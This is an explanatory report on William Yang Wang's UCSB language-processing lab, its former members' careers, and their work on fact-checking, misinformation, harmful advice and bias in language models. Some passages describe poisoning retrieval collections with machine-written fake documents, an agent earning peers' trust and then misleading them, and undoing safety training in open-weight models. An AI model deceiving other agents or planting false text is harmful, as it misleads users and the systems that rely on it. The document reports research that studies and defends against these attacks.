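# William Yang Wang's UC Santa Barbara lab and its former members' work on trustworthy AI

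## The lab, its former members and where they work now

William Yang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), has directed its natural language processing group since 2016. Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that deals with programs that read, write and translate human language. Part of the group's research concerns whether people can trust the output of such programs. This research covers three areas: checking claims and studying misinformation, testing models for harmful outputs and tracing those outputs to training data, and measuring the quality and ability of models. Eight people who worked on these subjects under Wang have since left: Wenhu Chen, Liangming Pan, Sharon Levy, Michael Saxon, Xinyi Wang, Alon Albalak, Wenda Xu and Xianjun Yang.

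Wang earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 2019 he has been Mellichamp Professor of Artificial Intelligence at UCSB and has directed its Center for Responsible Machine Learning and its Mind and Machine Intelligence Initiative. He became a full professor in August 2023. He is also the founder and chief executive of ChipAgents, which builds AI tools for chip design. His lab works on language processing in general, and trustworthy AI is only part of its output. His university page lists "responsible AI" as a research interest alongside language and vision, the science of generative AI, and neuro-symbolic reasoning (the combination of neural networks with formal logic).

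The eight are also only some of the lab's members. Wang lists 21 former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, including Xin Eric Wang, now at UC Santa Cruz; Mai ElSherief, at Northeastern University; and Wenyue Hua, at Microsoft Research.

### Basic terms

A language model is a program trained to predict and produce text. Developers first train it on a large body of text, called pretraining data, most of which usually comes from the public internet. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

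Because a model has processed so much text, a good answer may come from something general it has learned and can apply to new cases, or it may come from memorization, where the output follows the wording or frequencies of the pretraining data instead of generalising from it. A model that correctly adds two numbers only when that exact sum was common in its pretraining data has memorized sums instead of learning addition. The distinction also matters for false and harmful text, because a model can reproduce a rumour that appeared often enough in that data.

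Researchers use several names for work on these problems. Wang and Levy both use the term "responsible AI". In a 2024 University of Arizona faculty profile, *Fostering a Deep Understanding*, Pan spoke of trustworthy language models that are "logical, truthful and safe". In this report, trustworthy AI means research on whether a model's output is true, safe, fair and properly measured. Measurement is included because nobody can tell whether a model has become more truthful or less biased without a sound way of measuring it.

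Much of the lab's work consists of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A common task is fact verification, which means deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Given a table of match results and the claim that one team won more games than another, the program has to find the right rows, count the wins, compare them and return a verdict. Scoring this is easy because each item has one right answer. Scoring a translation, a summary or a picture is much harder because many different outputs are acceptable. Human judges can rate these, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers also build automatic metrics, which are programs that score generated text or images. A language model can also serve as the judge, but when it judges its own work there is a risk of self-bias, the tendency to rate its own output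 higher than outside judges do.

### Who supervised whom

Seven of the eight earned their doctorates at UCSB, and four of those seven had more than one adviser. Chen and Albalak each name Xifeng Yan alongside Wang, and Xu names Lei Li. Yang had three advisers, Linda Petzold, Wang and Stephen Wilson, and lists Petzold first. Levy, Saxon and Xinyi Wang mention no other doctoral adviser. Wang's own list omits the co-advisers, so all seven appear to be his students alone.

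The second adviser's role varies from paper to paper. Yan co-wrote several of Chen's early papers, on dialogue systems and on reasoning over knowledge graphs, but not the 2020 paper introducing a dataset for checking claims against tables, which Chen wrote with Wang and six others. Li co-wrote all four papers that Xu features under the evaluation of language models, so Li shares credit with Wang for Xu's work on metrics.

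Pan took his doctorate at the National University of Singapore under Min-Yen Kan and Tat-Seng Chua, with a thesis on generating questions from text. He first came to Wang's group in Santa Barbara as a visiting student, from August 2020 to July 2021. During that year, a conference accepted the earliest fact-checking paper in his announcements. After his doctorate, he worked with Preslav Nakov at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi in late 2022. He returned to Wang's group as a postdoctoral researcher in December 2022 and stayed until 2024.

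Yang began a doctorate in fluid mechanics at UCSB in January 2020 and gave it up in September 2021. Three years later, Yang finished a doctorate in computer science, despite having had no earlier training in the subject.

### Where they went

Wang's list gives an outdated or incomplete post for five of the eight. It lists Chen as an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, a post he still formally holds. Chen joined Waterloo and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, in August 2022, after a year at Google Research, but he describes himself in his CV as on leave from both. Since 3 November 2025 he has worked at Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and his duties there include building search agents and fine-tuning openly available models. His homepage, which is older than the CV, still lists a part-time job at Google DeepMind alongside his Waterloo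 post, but that job ended in July 2025 according to the CV.

Wang lists Yang under Meta, where Yang worked from December 2024 to December 2025. In February 2026 Yang joined Reflection AI, which develops open language models. Wang lists Saxon under the University of Washington, where he began a postdoctoral fellowship in the Tech Policy Lab in September 2025. The Siegel Family Endowment's *Michael Saxon* profile confirms the fellowship, which the foundation paid for under its 2025–2026 programme. Saxon has since become a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he works on the speech abilities of Gemini models across languages. This last move is reported on a copy of his homepage at another web address, which is slightly weaker evidence than the original. The Tech Policy Lab keeps his entry in its archives, which fits with his having left.

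Pan had evidently moved from the University of Arizona to Peking University by January 2026, though the exact date is unclear. He joined Arizona as an assistant professor in fall 2024, and the university's *Liangming Pan* directory page still lists him in that post. The page is most likely out of date; its latest entry is a data-mining course in fall 2025. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), which came out in January 2026, lists him at Peking University's School of Computer Science and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with a Peking University e-mail address. (The first author is Jianhui Chen, not Wenhu Chen.) Peking University's faculty pages also list an assistant professor of computational linguistics with the e-mail name "liangmingpan".

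Albalak became head of the data team at SynthLabs, an AI start-up, in April 2024, the month UCSB accepted Albalak's dissertation. Neither Wang's list nor Albalak's homepage gives a later job, but the newest item on the homepage dates from February 2025. In June 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a large collection of openly licensed text for pretraining, listed Albalak under Lila Sciences, a company that applies AI to laboratory research, with a footnote saying that Albalak did the work while at SynthLabs. Authors normally add such a note when they change employers before publication, so Lila Sciences is the later post.

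Levy, Xinyi Wang and Xu work where William Wang says they do. Levy went to Rutgers University after a postdoctoral fellowship at Johns Hopkins University, advised by Mark Dredze and Michelle Kaufman. Xinyi Wang works with Danqi Chen at Princeton, and Xu is a research scientist at Google.

The table lists the eight careers in the order people left Santa Barbara. The year Albalak started the doctorate comes from Albalak's résumé. Where only the final year of a doctorate is certain, the table gives only that year.

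| Person | Relation to Wang | Years at UCSB | First post after UCSB | Latest post | Profile or paper for the latest post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenhu Chen | Doctoral student, co-advised with Xifeng Yan | 2017–2021 | Google Research, research scientist | Perplexity, since November 2025; on leave from Waterloo | Chen's CV, with entries up to 2026 |
| Sharon Levy | Doctoral student | Doctorate 2023 | Johns Hopkins, postdoctoral fellow | Rutgers, assistant professor | Levy's homepage, with a notice for 2025–2026 |
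| Alon Albalak | Doctoral student, co-advised with Xifeng Yan | 2018–2024 | SynthLabs, data team lead | Lila Sciences | Kandpal and colleagues, June 2025 |
| Liangming Pan | Visiting student, then postdoctoral researcher | 2020–2021 and 2022–2024 | University of Arizona, assistant professor | Peking University, assistant professor | Chen and colleagues, January 2026; Peking University's faculty pages, undated |
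| Xianjun Yang | Doctoral student, co-advised with Linda Petzold and Stephen Wilson | 2021–2024 in computer science | Meta, research scientist | Reflection AI, since February 2026 | Yang's CV, 2026 |
| Michael Saxon | Doctoral student | 2020–2025 | University of Washington, postdoctoral fellow | Google DeepMind, research scientist, since 2026 | Saxon's homepage (copy), 2026 |
| Xinyi Wang | Doctoral student | Doctorate 2025 | Princeton, postdoctoral researcher | Princeton, postdoctoral researcher | Xinyi Wang's homepage, with entries up to May 2026 |
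| Wenda Xu | Doctoral student, co-advised with Lei Li | Doctorate 2025 | Google, research scientist | Google, research scientist | Xu's homepage, undated |

Four of the eight went first to a university and four to a company. According to the latest information, five work for companies, counting Chen, who is on leave, and three work at universities.

Lab members often worked in industry as interns before finishing their doctorates. Chen interned at Google Research in the second half of 2020, and William W. Cohen, one of his mentors there, became his manager in his first job. Yang interned at Meta until October 2024 and joined the company as a research scientist that December. Xu interned twice at Google, with its translation researchers in 2023 and its cloud AI researchers in 2024, and each internship led to a paper written with Google staff, Wang and Li. One of those papers, whose last author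 is Xu's Google mentor Markus Freitag, describes a way to find and repair errors in a model's output, which fits the lab's interest in measuring quality.

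## Checking claims and studying misinformation

### Datasets of true and false statements

The lab's work on misinformation goes back at least to 2017, when Wang released LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short political statements, in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017). He took the statements from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking website whose editors had rated each one on a six-step scale: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true and true. Most date from 2007 to 2016 and come from speeches, interviews, advertisements, debates and social media. Wang also recorded each speaker's party, job, home state and past ratings. Two earlier, similar datasets held 221 and 300 items, too few to train a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories).

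The first classifiers did poorly. Always guessing the most common label gets 20.8% of the test statements right, and the best text-only classifier, a small neural network, got 27.0%. Adding all the information about the speaker and setting raised this to 27.4%. Wang presented the gain as significant, but it amounts to about five more correct answers on 1,283 test statements. On a separate validation set, the same addition lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 24.7%.

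These programs used only a statement's wording to predict whether it was true, while PolitiFact's editors had checked documents and statistics. When Donald Trump said that US gross domestic product is never below zero, the editors found that growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years, which can't be determined from the sentence itself. Accuracy from wording alone has stayed low. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) lists 34.5% as the best earlier six-label accuracy without speaker information. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) merges the scale's two lowest labels, "pants on fire" and "false", because "pants on fire" marks a claim as ridiculous, not as less true.

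DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. They measured performance with the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each label equal weight. Standard models with no outside information scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models built to reason at length did little better, and web search brought moderate gains. The best models reached about 0.9 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could succeed by finding the right article and copying the rating. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the low scores don't show what current models can do.

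Researchers still use LIAR. *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025) trains older types of classifiers on it, and *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) uses claims from LIAR to study groups of language models in which one model decides the verdict.

*TabFact* (Chen et al., 2019, with William Wang as last author) gives a fact-checking program evidence to work from. It pairs 118,275 statements with 16,573 Wikipedia tables, and each statement is either supported or refuted by its table. Paid workers first wrote true statements, then rewrote them as false ones of similar style and length, without simply adding "not". For example, a table of California election results supports the statement that John E. Moss and Phillip Burton both won re-election. Replacing Burton with George Paul Miller makes the statement false, because Miller lost his party's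 renomination. A classifier that saw the statements without the tables got 50.5% right, which is about chance, so the wording alone did little to reveal which statements were false.

The team tried two kinds of model:

- **Table-BERT** turns the table into simple sentences, such as "row one's game is 51". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, then reads these together with the statement and estimates how likely it is that the table supports it.
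- **The Latent Program Algorithm** turns the statement into a small computer program. It searches through combinations of about 50 operations, such as counting or filtering rows. A trained ranking model then picks one of the resulting programs, and its output on the table is the verdict.

Both models correctly classified about 65% of the full test set. They scored about 79% on simple statements, which mostly concern a single row, and 58% on complex ones. On a smaller sample of about 2,000 statements, the best model scored 68.9%, while the majority vote of five people scored 92.1%.

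The 65% accuracy overstates how well the program method works, because a wrong program can still return the right answer when there are only two to choose from. From a manual check of 100 statements, Chen and colleagues estimated that the search found a correct program less than 30% of the time. Table-BERT had a different fault, failing on some easy statements while getting hard ones right.

These scores reflect the state of the field in 2019, and research on the task continues with newer models. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026), which cites TabFact, studies how to improve the instructions given to a language model. *ClaimDB* (2026) is a benchmark for checking claims against large structured data, whereas TabFact's tables have fewer than 50 rows.

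Levy's dataset, Fakeddit, is much larger and adds images. *r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019) describes a collection of 1,063,106 posts from 22 subreddits, the themed forums of the discussion site Reddit. About 64% of the posts combine text with an image. The team labelled each subreddit, and every post took the label of its subreddit. For example, headlines from the satirical newspaper The Onion count as satire, and posts in a US news forum count as true. To limit errors, the team dropped posts that Reddit users had voted down and read ten posts from each subreddit to check that they fitted its theme.

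The labels therefore describe forums rather than individual claims. "True" includes everyday photographs with accurate captions, and "fake" includes jokes such as invented album covers. A classifier can do well by recognising how people write in a particular forum, without learning anything about truth. For instance, all the manipulated images come from the comments of one photo-editing forum, and the best model misclassified only 3.3% of them, compared with 55.7% of the posts written by bots. When two of the researchers labelled 150 posts by hand, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. For LIAR, a check of PolitiFact's analyses gave 0.82 on the same scale.

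The best Fakeddit model, which used both text and images, scored 89.1% at telling true posts from fake ones and 85.9% at sorting posts into six categories. Text alone gave 86.4% and 76.8%, so the images helped more with the finer categories. Comparing the six-category score with the first result on LIAR, which was a third as high, means little because LIAR's labels record a journalist's judgment of each statement. In *FineFake*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticised fake-news benchmarks that draw on a single platform or topic, and Fakeddit draws only on Reddit. Their dataset has just 16,909 items but covers eight platforms.

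### Splitting a claim into steps

*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), Pan's main fact-checking paper from his time in the lab, presents ProgramFC, a system for claims that cannot be checked against a single document. Like the program method for tables, ProgramFC turns a claim into a program and runs it, but here a language model writes the program in near-ordinary English. This model is Codex, which OpenAI trained on computer code, and it is given 20 worked examples. A second language model, Google's FLAN-T5, then answers the questions and checks the simple statements in the program.

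Take the claim that James Cameron and the director of the film *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. ProgramFC handles it in four steps:

1. It checks the statement "James Cameron was born in Canada", which is true.
2. It asks who directed *Interstellar* and stores the answer, Christopher Nolan.
3. It puts that name into a new statement, "Christopher Nolan was born in Canada", and checks it. This is false, since Nolan was born in London.
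4. It combines the results of steps 1 and 3 with "and". One of them is false, so the whole claim is false.

A claim can have more than one valid program, so the full version of the system writes five and takes the majority verdict. Because the steps are visible, a reader can see where a wrong verdict came from.

The team tested ProgramFC on two sets of claims about Wikipedia content, and it beat seven other methods in seven of eight comparisons. Each claim in one of the sets, HOVER, takes two, three or four linked facts to check. With the right evidence supplied, ProgramFC scored 66.8 out of 100 (macro F1) on the four-fact claims, compared with 58.1 for FLAN-T5, which judged the whole claim at once. On two-fact claims, ProgramFC led FLAN-T5 by only two points and did worse than a model trained on about 885,000 labelled examples.

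Splitting a claim also helps find evidence. Nolan's name does not appear in the original claim, so a search based on the claim alone may miss his page. On four-fact claims, searching step by step improved the retrieval of the needed paragraphs by 37.1%. The verdicts improved much less. When ProgramFC had to find its own evidence, its best score was 59.2, against 57.3 for the best alternative. With no evidence, it did only slightly better than chance on HOVER.

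Pan and colleagues also examined 300 wrong verdicts. For two-fact claims, 71% of the programs were correct, and the error came from a wrong intermediate answer. For four-fact claims, 77% of the programs were faulty. One faulty program checked a claim that the ghost town of Emery was near a certain city. It looked up which city is near Emery, then checked whether that city, instead of Emery, was near the one in the claim.

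ProgramFC had more trouble with claims whose wording does not show the steps needed to check them. To check that Aristotle could not have used a laptop, a program has to compare the dates of his life with the date the laptop was invented, and Codex struggled to recognize that this comparison was needed. The authors considered this a real obstacle to checking everyday claims. ProgramFC also took four to five times as much computing time as asking FLAN-T5 directly.

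ProgramFC's scores are dated because Codex and FLAN-T5, the models it used, are now several generations old, but the idea of splitting claims has lasted. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) breaks complex claims into small facts, and its datasets include HOVER and LIAR. Wang's co-authors on ProgramFC include Kan, who supervised Pan's doctorate, and Nakov, who worked with Pan in Abu Dhabi, so Wang's lab shares the credit for it.

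### False text written by language models

A fact-checking system that searches for evidence depends on the text it finds. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) examines what happens when some of that text is false and was written by a language model. The first author is Yikang Pan, and the co-authors include Liangming Pan, Chen (by then at Waterloo), Kan, Nakov and Wang.

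The team studied question-answering systems in which a retriever searches a large collection of text for relevant passages and a reader produces an answer from them. They used 1,500 questions about Wikipedia content and 1,534 about COVID-19 news. For each question, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write one fake document and added it to the collection. The fake passages never made up more than about 0.1% of the text.

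GPT-3.5 wrote the documents in four ways. In the first, the team asked for background on the question, so any errors were accidental. In the second, they asked for an article supporting a chosen false answer. In the third, GPT-3.5 changed a few details of a real article, and in the fourth, it restated the false answer in ten wordings. One question was how effective Anthony Fauci hoped a COVID-19 vaccine would be. The real answer was at least 70%, and the fake documents gave 50%.

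The table shows the share of Wikipedia questions that two of the four systems each answered correctly. The first pairs a neural retriever with a reader trained for the task, and the second pairs keyword search with GPT-3.5 as the reader.

| Fake text in the collection | Neural retriever, trained reader | Keyword search, GPT-3.5 reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 28.2% |
| Background with accidental errors | 47.4% | 28.3% |
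| Article supporting a false answer | 42.3% | 22.6% |
| Real article with changed details | 42.8% | 19.2% |
| False answer in ten wordings | 30.5% | 3.5% |

The paper's headline result, a relative drop of 87%, comes from the last figure in the right-hand column. That is the worst case, and the better system lost 39% under the same attack. Repetition did the most damage, even though a person could easily spot such text. Accidental errors did little harm on Wikipedia questions but cut accuracy by 15% to 39% on COVID-19 news, where the collection did not have as much good evidence to compete with them. The attacks were also well aimed, since each fake document addressed a question the team already planned to ask.

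None of the three defences solved the problem:

- **A detector for machine-written text** worked very well when its training data came from the same source as the fakes. Trained on other machine-written text, it was little better than guessing.
- **A warning in the reader's instructions** that some passages might mislead helped against one attack, made no difference against another and did harm against a third.
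- **Voting** worked best. The system split the passages into groups, produced an answer from each group and took the most common one. Against the ten-wordings attack, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.0%, still well short of the 37.1% that GPT-3.5 had reached with a clean collection. Voting also costs more, because the reader has to run several times.

Giving the reader more passages to try to dilute the false ones helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the exact figures no longer matter much. The set-up matters more now, because, as DeVerna and colleagues note, mainstream chatbots increasingly come with web search.

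### After Santa Barbara

At UCSB, Levy had also studied whether language models memorize conspiracy theories. At Rutgers, Levy turned to dog whistles, political expressions that sound harmless to most people but carry a second, often hateful, message for an intended audience. "Dual citizens", for example, can be an antisemitic reference to the supposed disloyalty of Jewish people. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) sets a task about dog whistles. Levy is the fourth of its five authors, and the others, including Levy's former adviser Dredze, were at Johns Hopkins.

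Moderators usually rely on lists of known dog whistles, which go out of date. In the FETCH! task, a program receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest. The three collections are 16,000 Reddit posts that all contain a dog whistle, about 300,000 posts from Gab (a social network popular with the far right), and 7 million tweets, most of them harmless. The scoring, out of 100, favours programs that raise few false alarms, because a person would have to review whatever the programs find.

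Nearly all the older methods, which look for words used in similar contexts, scored below 5. The team's system, EarShot, starts from posts with known dog whistles and finds the posts closest to them in meaning. It then either asks a language model to list the dog whistles or filters the posts for hate speech and extracts keywords. It scored 23.3 on Reddit but only 5.7 on Gab and 4.6 on Twitter. In its best Twitter run, one in ten suggestions was right, and it found only 1.5% of the dog whistles.

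EarShot missed emoji, ambiguous phrases such as "Federal Reserve", and many of the recent terms that the task is meant to find. The scoring also counts only expressions on an existing list as correct, so a new dog whistle would count as a mistake. Sasse and colleagues used small open models from 2023 and 2024, and the results may differ with current ones. The paper's subject also differs somewhat from Fakeddit's, since a dog whistle need not be a false claim. Levy's 2026 papers on the *Sharon Levy* page of the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, are about bias and refusals, not misinformation.

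Pan has stayed closer to the question of which sources a model should believe. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied groups of AI agents, meaning language models that see one another's answers before giving their own. Pan, at Peking University, is the ninth of eleven authors, and Kan is the last. Wang is not an author, but the paper cites as one motivation a 2024 paper by Amayuelas, Pan, Wang and others showing that a persuasive, deceptive agent can mislead a group.

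The team first tested whether models learn from their peers' past performance. They trained small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and showed them five earlier rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong. Then they swapped the peers' behaviour, so that the reliable one gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the better record should have done much worse. On maths problems where the peers showed their reasoning, one model's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it had mostly ignored the record. The models still relied heavily on their peers. When both peers were wrong and showed only their answers, the same model got 5.4% of problems right, compared with 64.9% when trained to work alone.

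The proposed method separates judging the peers from answering the question. In the first stage, the model reads only the earlier rounds and writes a profile of each peer, ending with the name of the one it judges most reliable. In the second stage, it is given the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, and gives its own answer. Training rewards the model separately for naming the right peer. Larger models used the two stages without this training.

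In the hardest test, three of the four peers argued for wrong answers and the fourth argued for the correct one, which the team had supplied. On difficult science questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 90% right both alone and when it combined the peers' answers without their history. With the new method it got 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 92.5% to 97.5%. The test had only 40 questions, so Gemini 3 Pro gained four correct answers and GPT-5.2 gained two. When none of the peers were trying to deceive, the method sometimes lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score.

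One peer was always reliable in these tests, so a good record was a safe guide. When the team repeated the swap with the new method, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, fell by more than 40%. This confirms that the model was using the peers' records, but it also means an agent could earn trust with correct answers and then mislead the group. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave peers whose reliability changes to future research.

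## Testing for harmful outputs and tracing them to training data

### Conspiracy theories in a model's output

A model can produce false text even when nobody has asked it to mislead. In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021), Levy, Saxon and Wang tested whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, repeats conspiracy theories from its pretraining data. They had no access to that data, so they could only study the model's output.

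The team started from Wikipedia's pages on conspiracy theories and kept 17 topics that most of the paid workers they asked had heard of, including the Moon landing and the death of Marilyn Monroe. They turned each topic into a neutral opening, such as "The Earth is", and had GPT-2 continue it 20 times. Seven workers then compared each text with a summary of the known theories on that topic, and the team rechecked the texts that a clear majority had marked. A text counted only if it presented the theory as true.

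Levy and colleagues distinguished three ways a model could arrive at such a text: copying a passage word for word, restating an idea from its training data, or making up a claim that matches no existing theory. They excluded the made-up claims by comparing the texts with known theories. Without the training data, they could not separate copying from restating, so they counted both as memorization.

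They also ran an automatic check, generating 5,000 conspiracy theories with GPT-2 at each of three randomness settings and using a script to search Google for each one. At the two less random settings, theories to which GPT-2 assigned higher probability also matched the search results more closely. This is consistent with memorization, but common phrases would be probable and easy to find online even without it.

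Two things raised the rate of conspiracy theories:

- **Model size.** The largest version tested, with 762 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), affirmed a theory in nearly 10% of its texts. The rate was about half that for the 345-million version and little more than 1% for the 117-million version.
- **Less randomness.** A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. The rate generally rose as the team lowered the temperature, then dipped slightly when GPT-2 always chose the most probable word.

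The paper interprets the effect of size as a sign that larger models memorize more. But smaller models also write less coherently, and may fail to state a theory clearly. The paper suggests keeping such text out of the training data, outweighing it with accurate text on the same topics, or using smaller models. Developers have since built far larger models, which leaves the two remedies that involve data.

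### Comparing answers with the pretraining data

Three years later, in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Xinyi Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) studied how closely the answers of models with public pretraining data follow the frequencies of phrases in that data. Albalak, by then at SynthLabs, and William Wang were among the seven authors.

Their measure does not require a model to copy whole passages. It works in four steps:

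1. Take short phrases from a task's questions and answers, and keep the pairs that are close in meaning. In translation, a pair might be a phrase and its equivalent in the other language.
2. Count how often both phrases occur in the same document of the pretraining data, and divide by how often the question phrase occurs at all. If "Eiffel Tower" occurred 1,000 times, 600 of them alongside "Paris", the result would be 0.6.
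3. Calculate the probability that the language model gives to the answer phrase when it processes the question.
4. Rank all the pairs by each of the two numbers and compare the rankings. The result is a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

The paper calls this correlation distributional memorization. A high value means the model favours answers that often appeared with the question's wording in its training data. The paper treats a low value as generalization.

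The main tests used Pythia, a family of open models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was pretrained on the Pile, a collection of about 207 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The team also ran some tests on two OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma, a collection of 3 trillion tokens. They checked that the Pile shared no long runs of words with the test questions, so Pythia could not have been trained on them.

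| Task | Correlation with phrase counts | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Strongest, above 0.35 | Rose |
| Exam questions that mainly need knowledge (MMLU) | Above 0.25 | Fell |
| Exam questions that mainly need reasoning (MMLU) | Generally weaker | Fell |
| Translation (WMT-09) | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur in the data |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Not significant | Rankings moved further apart |

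Performance on trivia therefore depended most on memorization. Larger models did better on every task, but the correlation grew with model size only on trivia. *Too Big to Think* (2025), a later paper on memorization in language models, cites this contrast between knowledge and reasoning as background.

A correlation cannot show that the data caused the answers, so the team also estimated how much training on particular documents improved the models' predictions. Documents containing both phrases of a pair helped more than those containing only the answer phrase. In the largest model, the effect was greatest for trivia. The team checked only 50 documents for each test question.

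The result for maths is weaker than the result for trivia. Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the maths problems, so their results provide little evidence of how a capable model reasons. The measure also counts low memorization as generalization, even though a model that fails to learn the patterns in its data would score low on memorization too.

The team also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the instructions for each task. Wording closer to the pretraining data helped with trivia. One Pythia model got 17% right with it, compared with 9% with more distant wording. For maths, the more distant wording did better, but by at most 1.6 percentage points.

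If a model's answers depend on its data, developers can change the answers by choosing different data. Albalak's *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reviews methods for selecting data and sets out a common framework for comparing them. A journal accepted the survey in July 2024. Albalak's dissertation was also about improving language models through their data.

Much of Albalak's work on data focuses more on performance than on safety. In *About Me*, Albalak describes a 2023 method that adjusts the mix of data sources during training. It needed 19% fewer training steps to match the next best method's accuracy at predicting text. Xinyi Wang has since worked on data selection too, in a forthcoming paper with Danqi Chen and Vedant Badoni that uses links between web pages to choose pretraining data.

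### Dangerous everyday advice

Levy next studied advice that could injure someone who followed it. *SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022) looks at advice that contains no violent language and takes common sense to recognise as dangerous, such as throwing water on a grease fire. The team included four researchers from Columbia University and one from the University of Pennsylvania.

The team collected about 17,000 posts from two Reddit forums where people give bad advice as a joke. Paid workers picked out 2,147 that could cause physical harm. Other workers then judged whether a child would know not to follow each one, and the team kept the 370 that a child might follow. After rewriting, the dataset had 367 everyday situations with 370 pieces of dangerous advice, plus 1,095 pieces of safe advice that workers wrote for the same situations. Because both kinds of advice concern the same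 situations, a model cannot tell them apart by topic.

In the first test, three models completed each situation three times. Workers judged 1.5% of GPT-2's completions to be dangerous, 0.5% of those from its successor, GPT-3, and 7% of those from COMET-GPT2, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on facts about everyday life. The extra knowledge did not make COMET-GPT2 safer, partly because it proposed an action more often than GPT-2 and GPT-3, which often gave no advice at all.

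The team then asked GPT-3 whether each piece of advice might cause harm. It classified 88.8% of the safe advice correctly but only 75.9% of the dangerous advice. For example, it wrongly classified spraying a lubricant on squeaking brake discs as safe. The team tried only one wording of the question, and another might have given a different result.

In 2023, Levy, Alex Mei and William Wang described a system that looks up missing facts in trustworthy sources before judging the advice. The system improved accuracy on SafeText by 5.9 percentage points, according to the abstract on the *Sharon Levy* page.

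In *ASSERT* (Mei, Levy and Wang, 2023), the same three researchers then tested whether a model's judgement changes with the wording of a question. They turned SafeText's advice into questions and had language models rephrase them, for example by replacing "should you" with "would it be wise to". People checked that the meaning stayed the same. For a second test, they had ChatGPT write new dangerous scenarios similar to the originals.

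The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy changed from its score on the original questions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Alpaca and Vicuna are small open models from 2023.

| Model | Safe advice, reworded | Dangerous advice, reworded | New dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.8* | −1.8 | +4.3* |
| GPT-4 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Alpaca | −7.3* | −1.5 | +4.6* |
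| Vicuna | −4.2* | −7.3* | +7.1* |

GPT-4 was the most stable. Most of the significant losses were on safe advice, which the models were more likely to call dangerous when it was reworded.

The paper's headline figure, a difference of up to 11 points, includes gains as well as losses. The largest change was an 11.3-point improvement by Vicuna on new outdoor scenarios. The new scenarios were probably easier, since workers had removed those whose danger was hard to see.

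The comparison uses overall accuracy, which would not change if rewording turned ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. Answers may therefore be less stable than the table suggests. In a separate test, deliberately misleading information raised GPT-4's error rate by 17.3 points, more than twice the rise for GPT-3.5, so stability under rewording did not mean resistance to misleading information.

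### Bias in answers

Levy had also studied bias while in Wang's lab. A 2022 paper by Levy, Wang and others found that, in text about US senators and professors, GPT-2 treated women as junior and men as senior more often than the facts warranted.

At Johns Hopkins, Levy and four colleagues studied how language models decide conflicts between romantic partners. In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024), they gave the partners men's, women's or gender-neutral names, in nine combinations, and compared the models' decisions. All the models favoured partners with women's names most, then neutral names, then men's names. Safety measures reduced the bias but did not remove it.

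Levy's 2026 work looks for bias that is harder to see. Fatima Jahara, Dredze and Levy built logic puzzles in three versions that had the same structure but whose solutions fitted a gender stereotype, contradicted it or were neutral. Models solved the puzzles more accurately when the solution fitted the stereotype. Since the logic was the same, this suggests that the stereotype caused the difference. Another 2026 paper, by Adel Khorramrouz and Levy, found that models refuse to write harmful content about some groups more readily than about others, which means a safety measure can also introduce bias.

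### Protecting outside testers

Wang and Yang also showed that safety training can be undone in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers can test such models on their own computers, but they usually need an account to test a model that a company runs, and the company can close that account.

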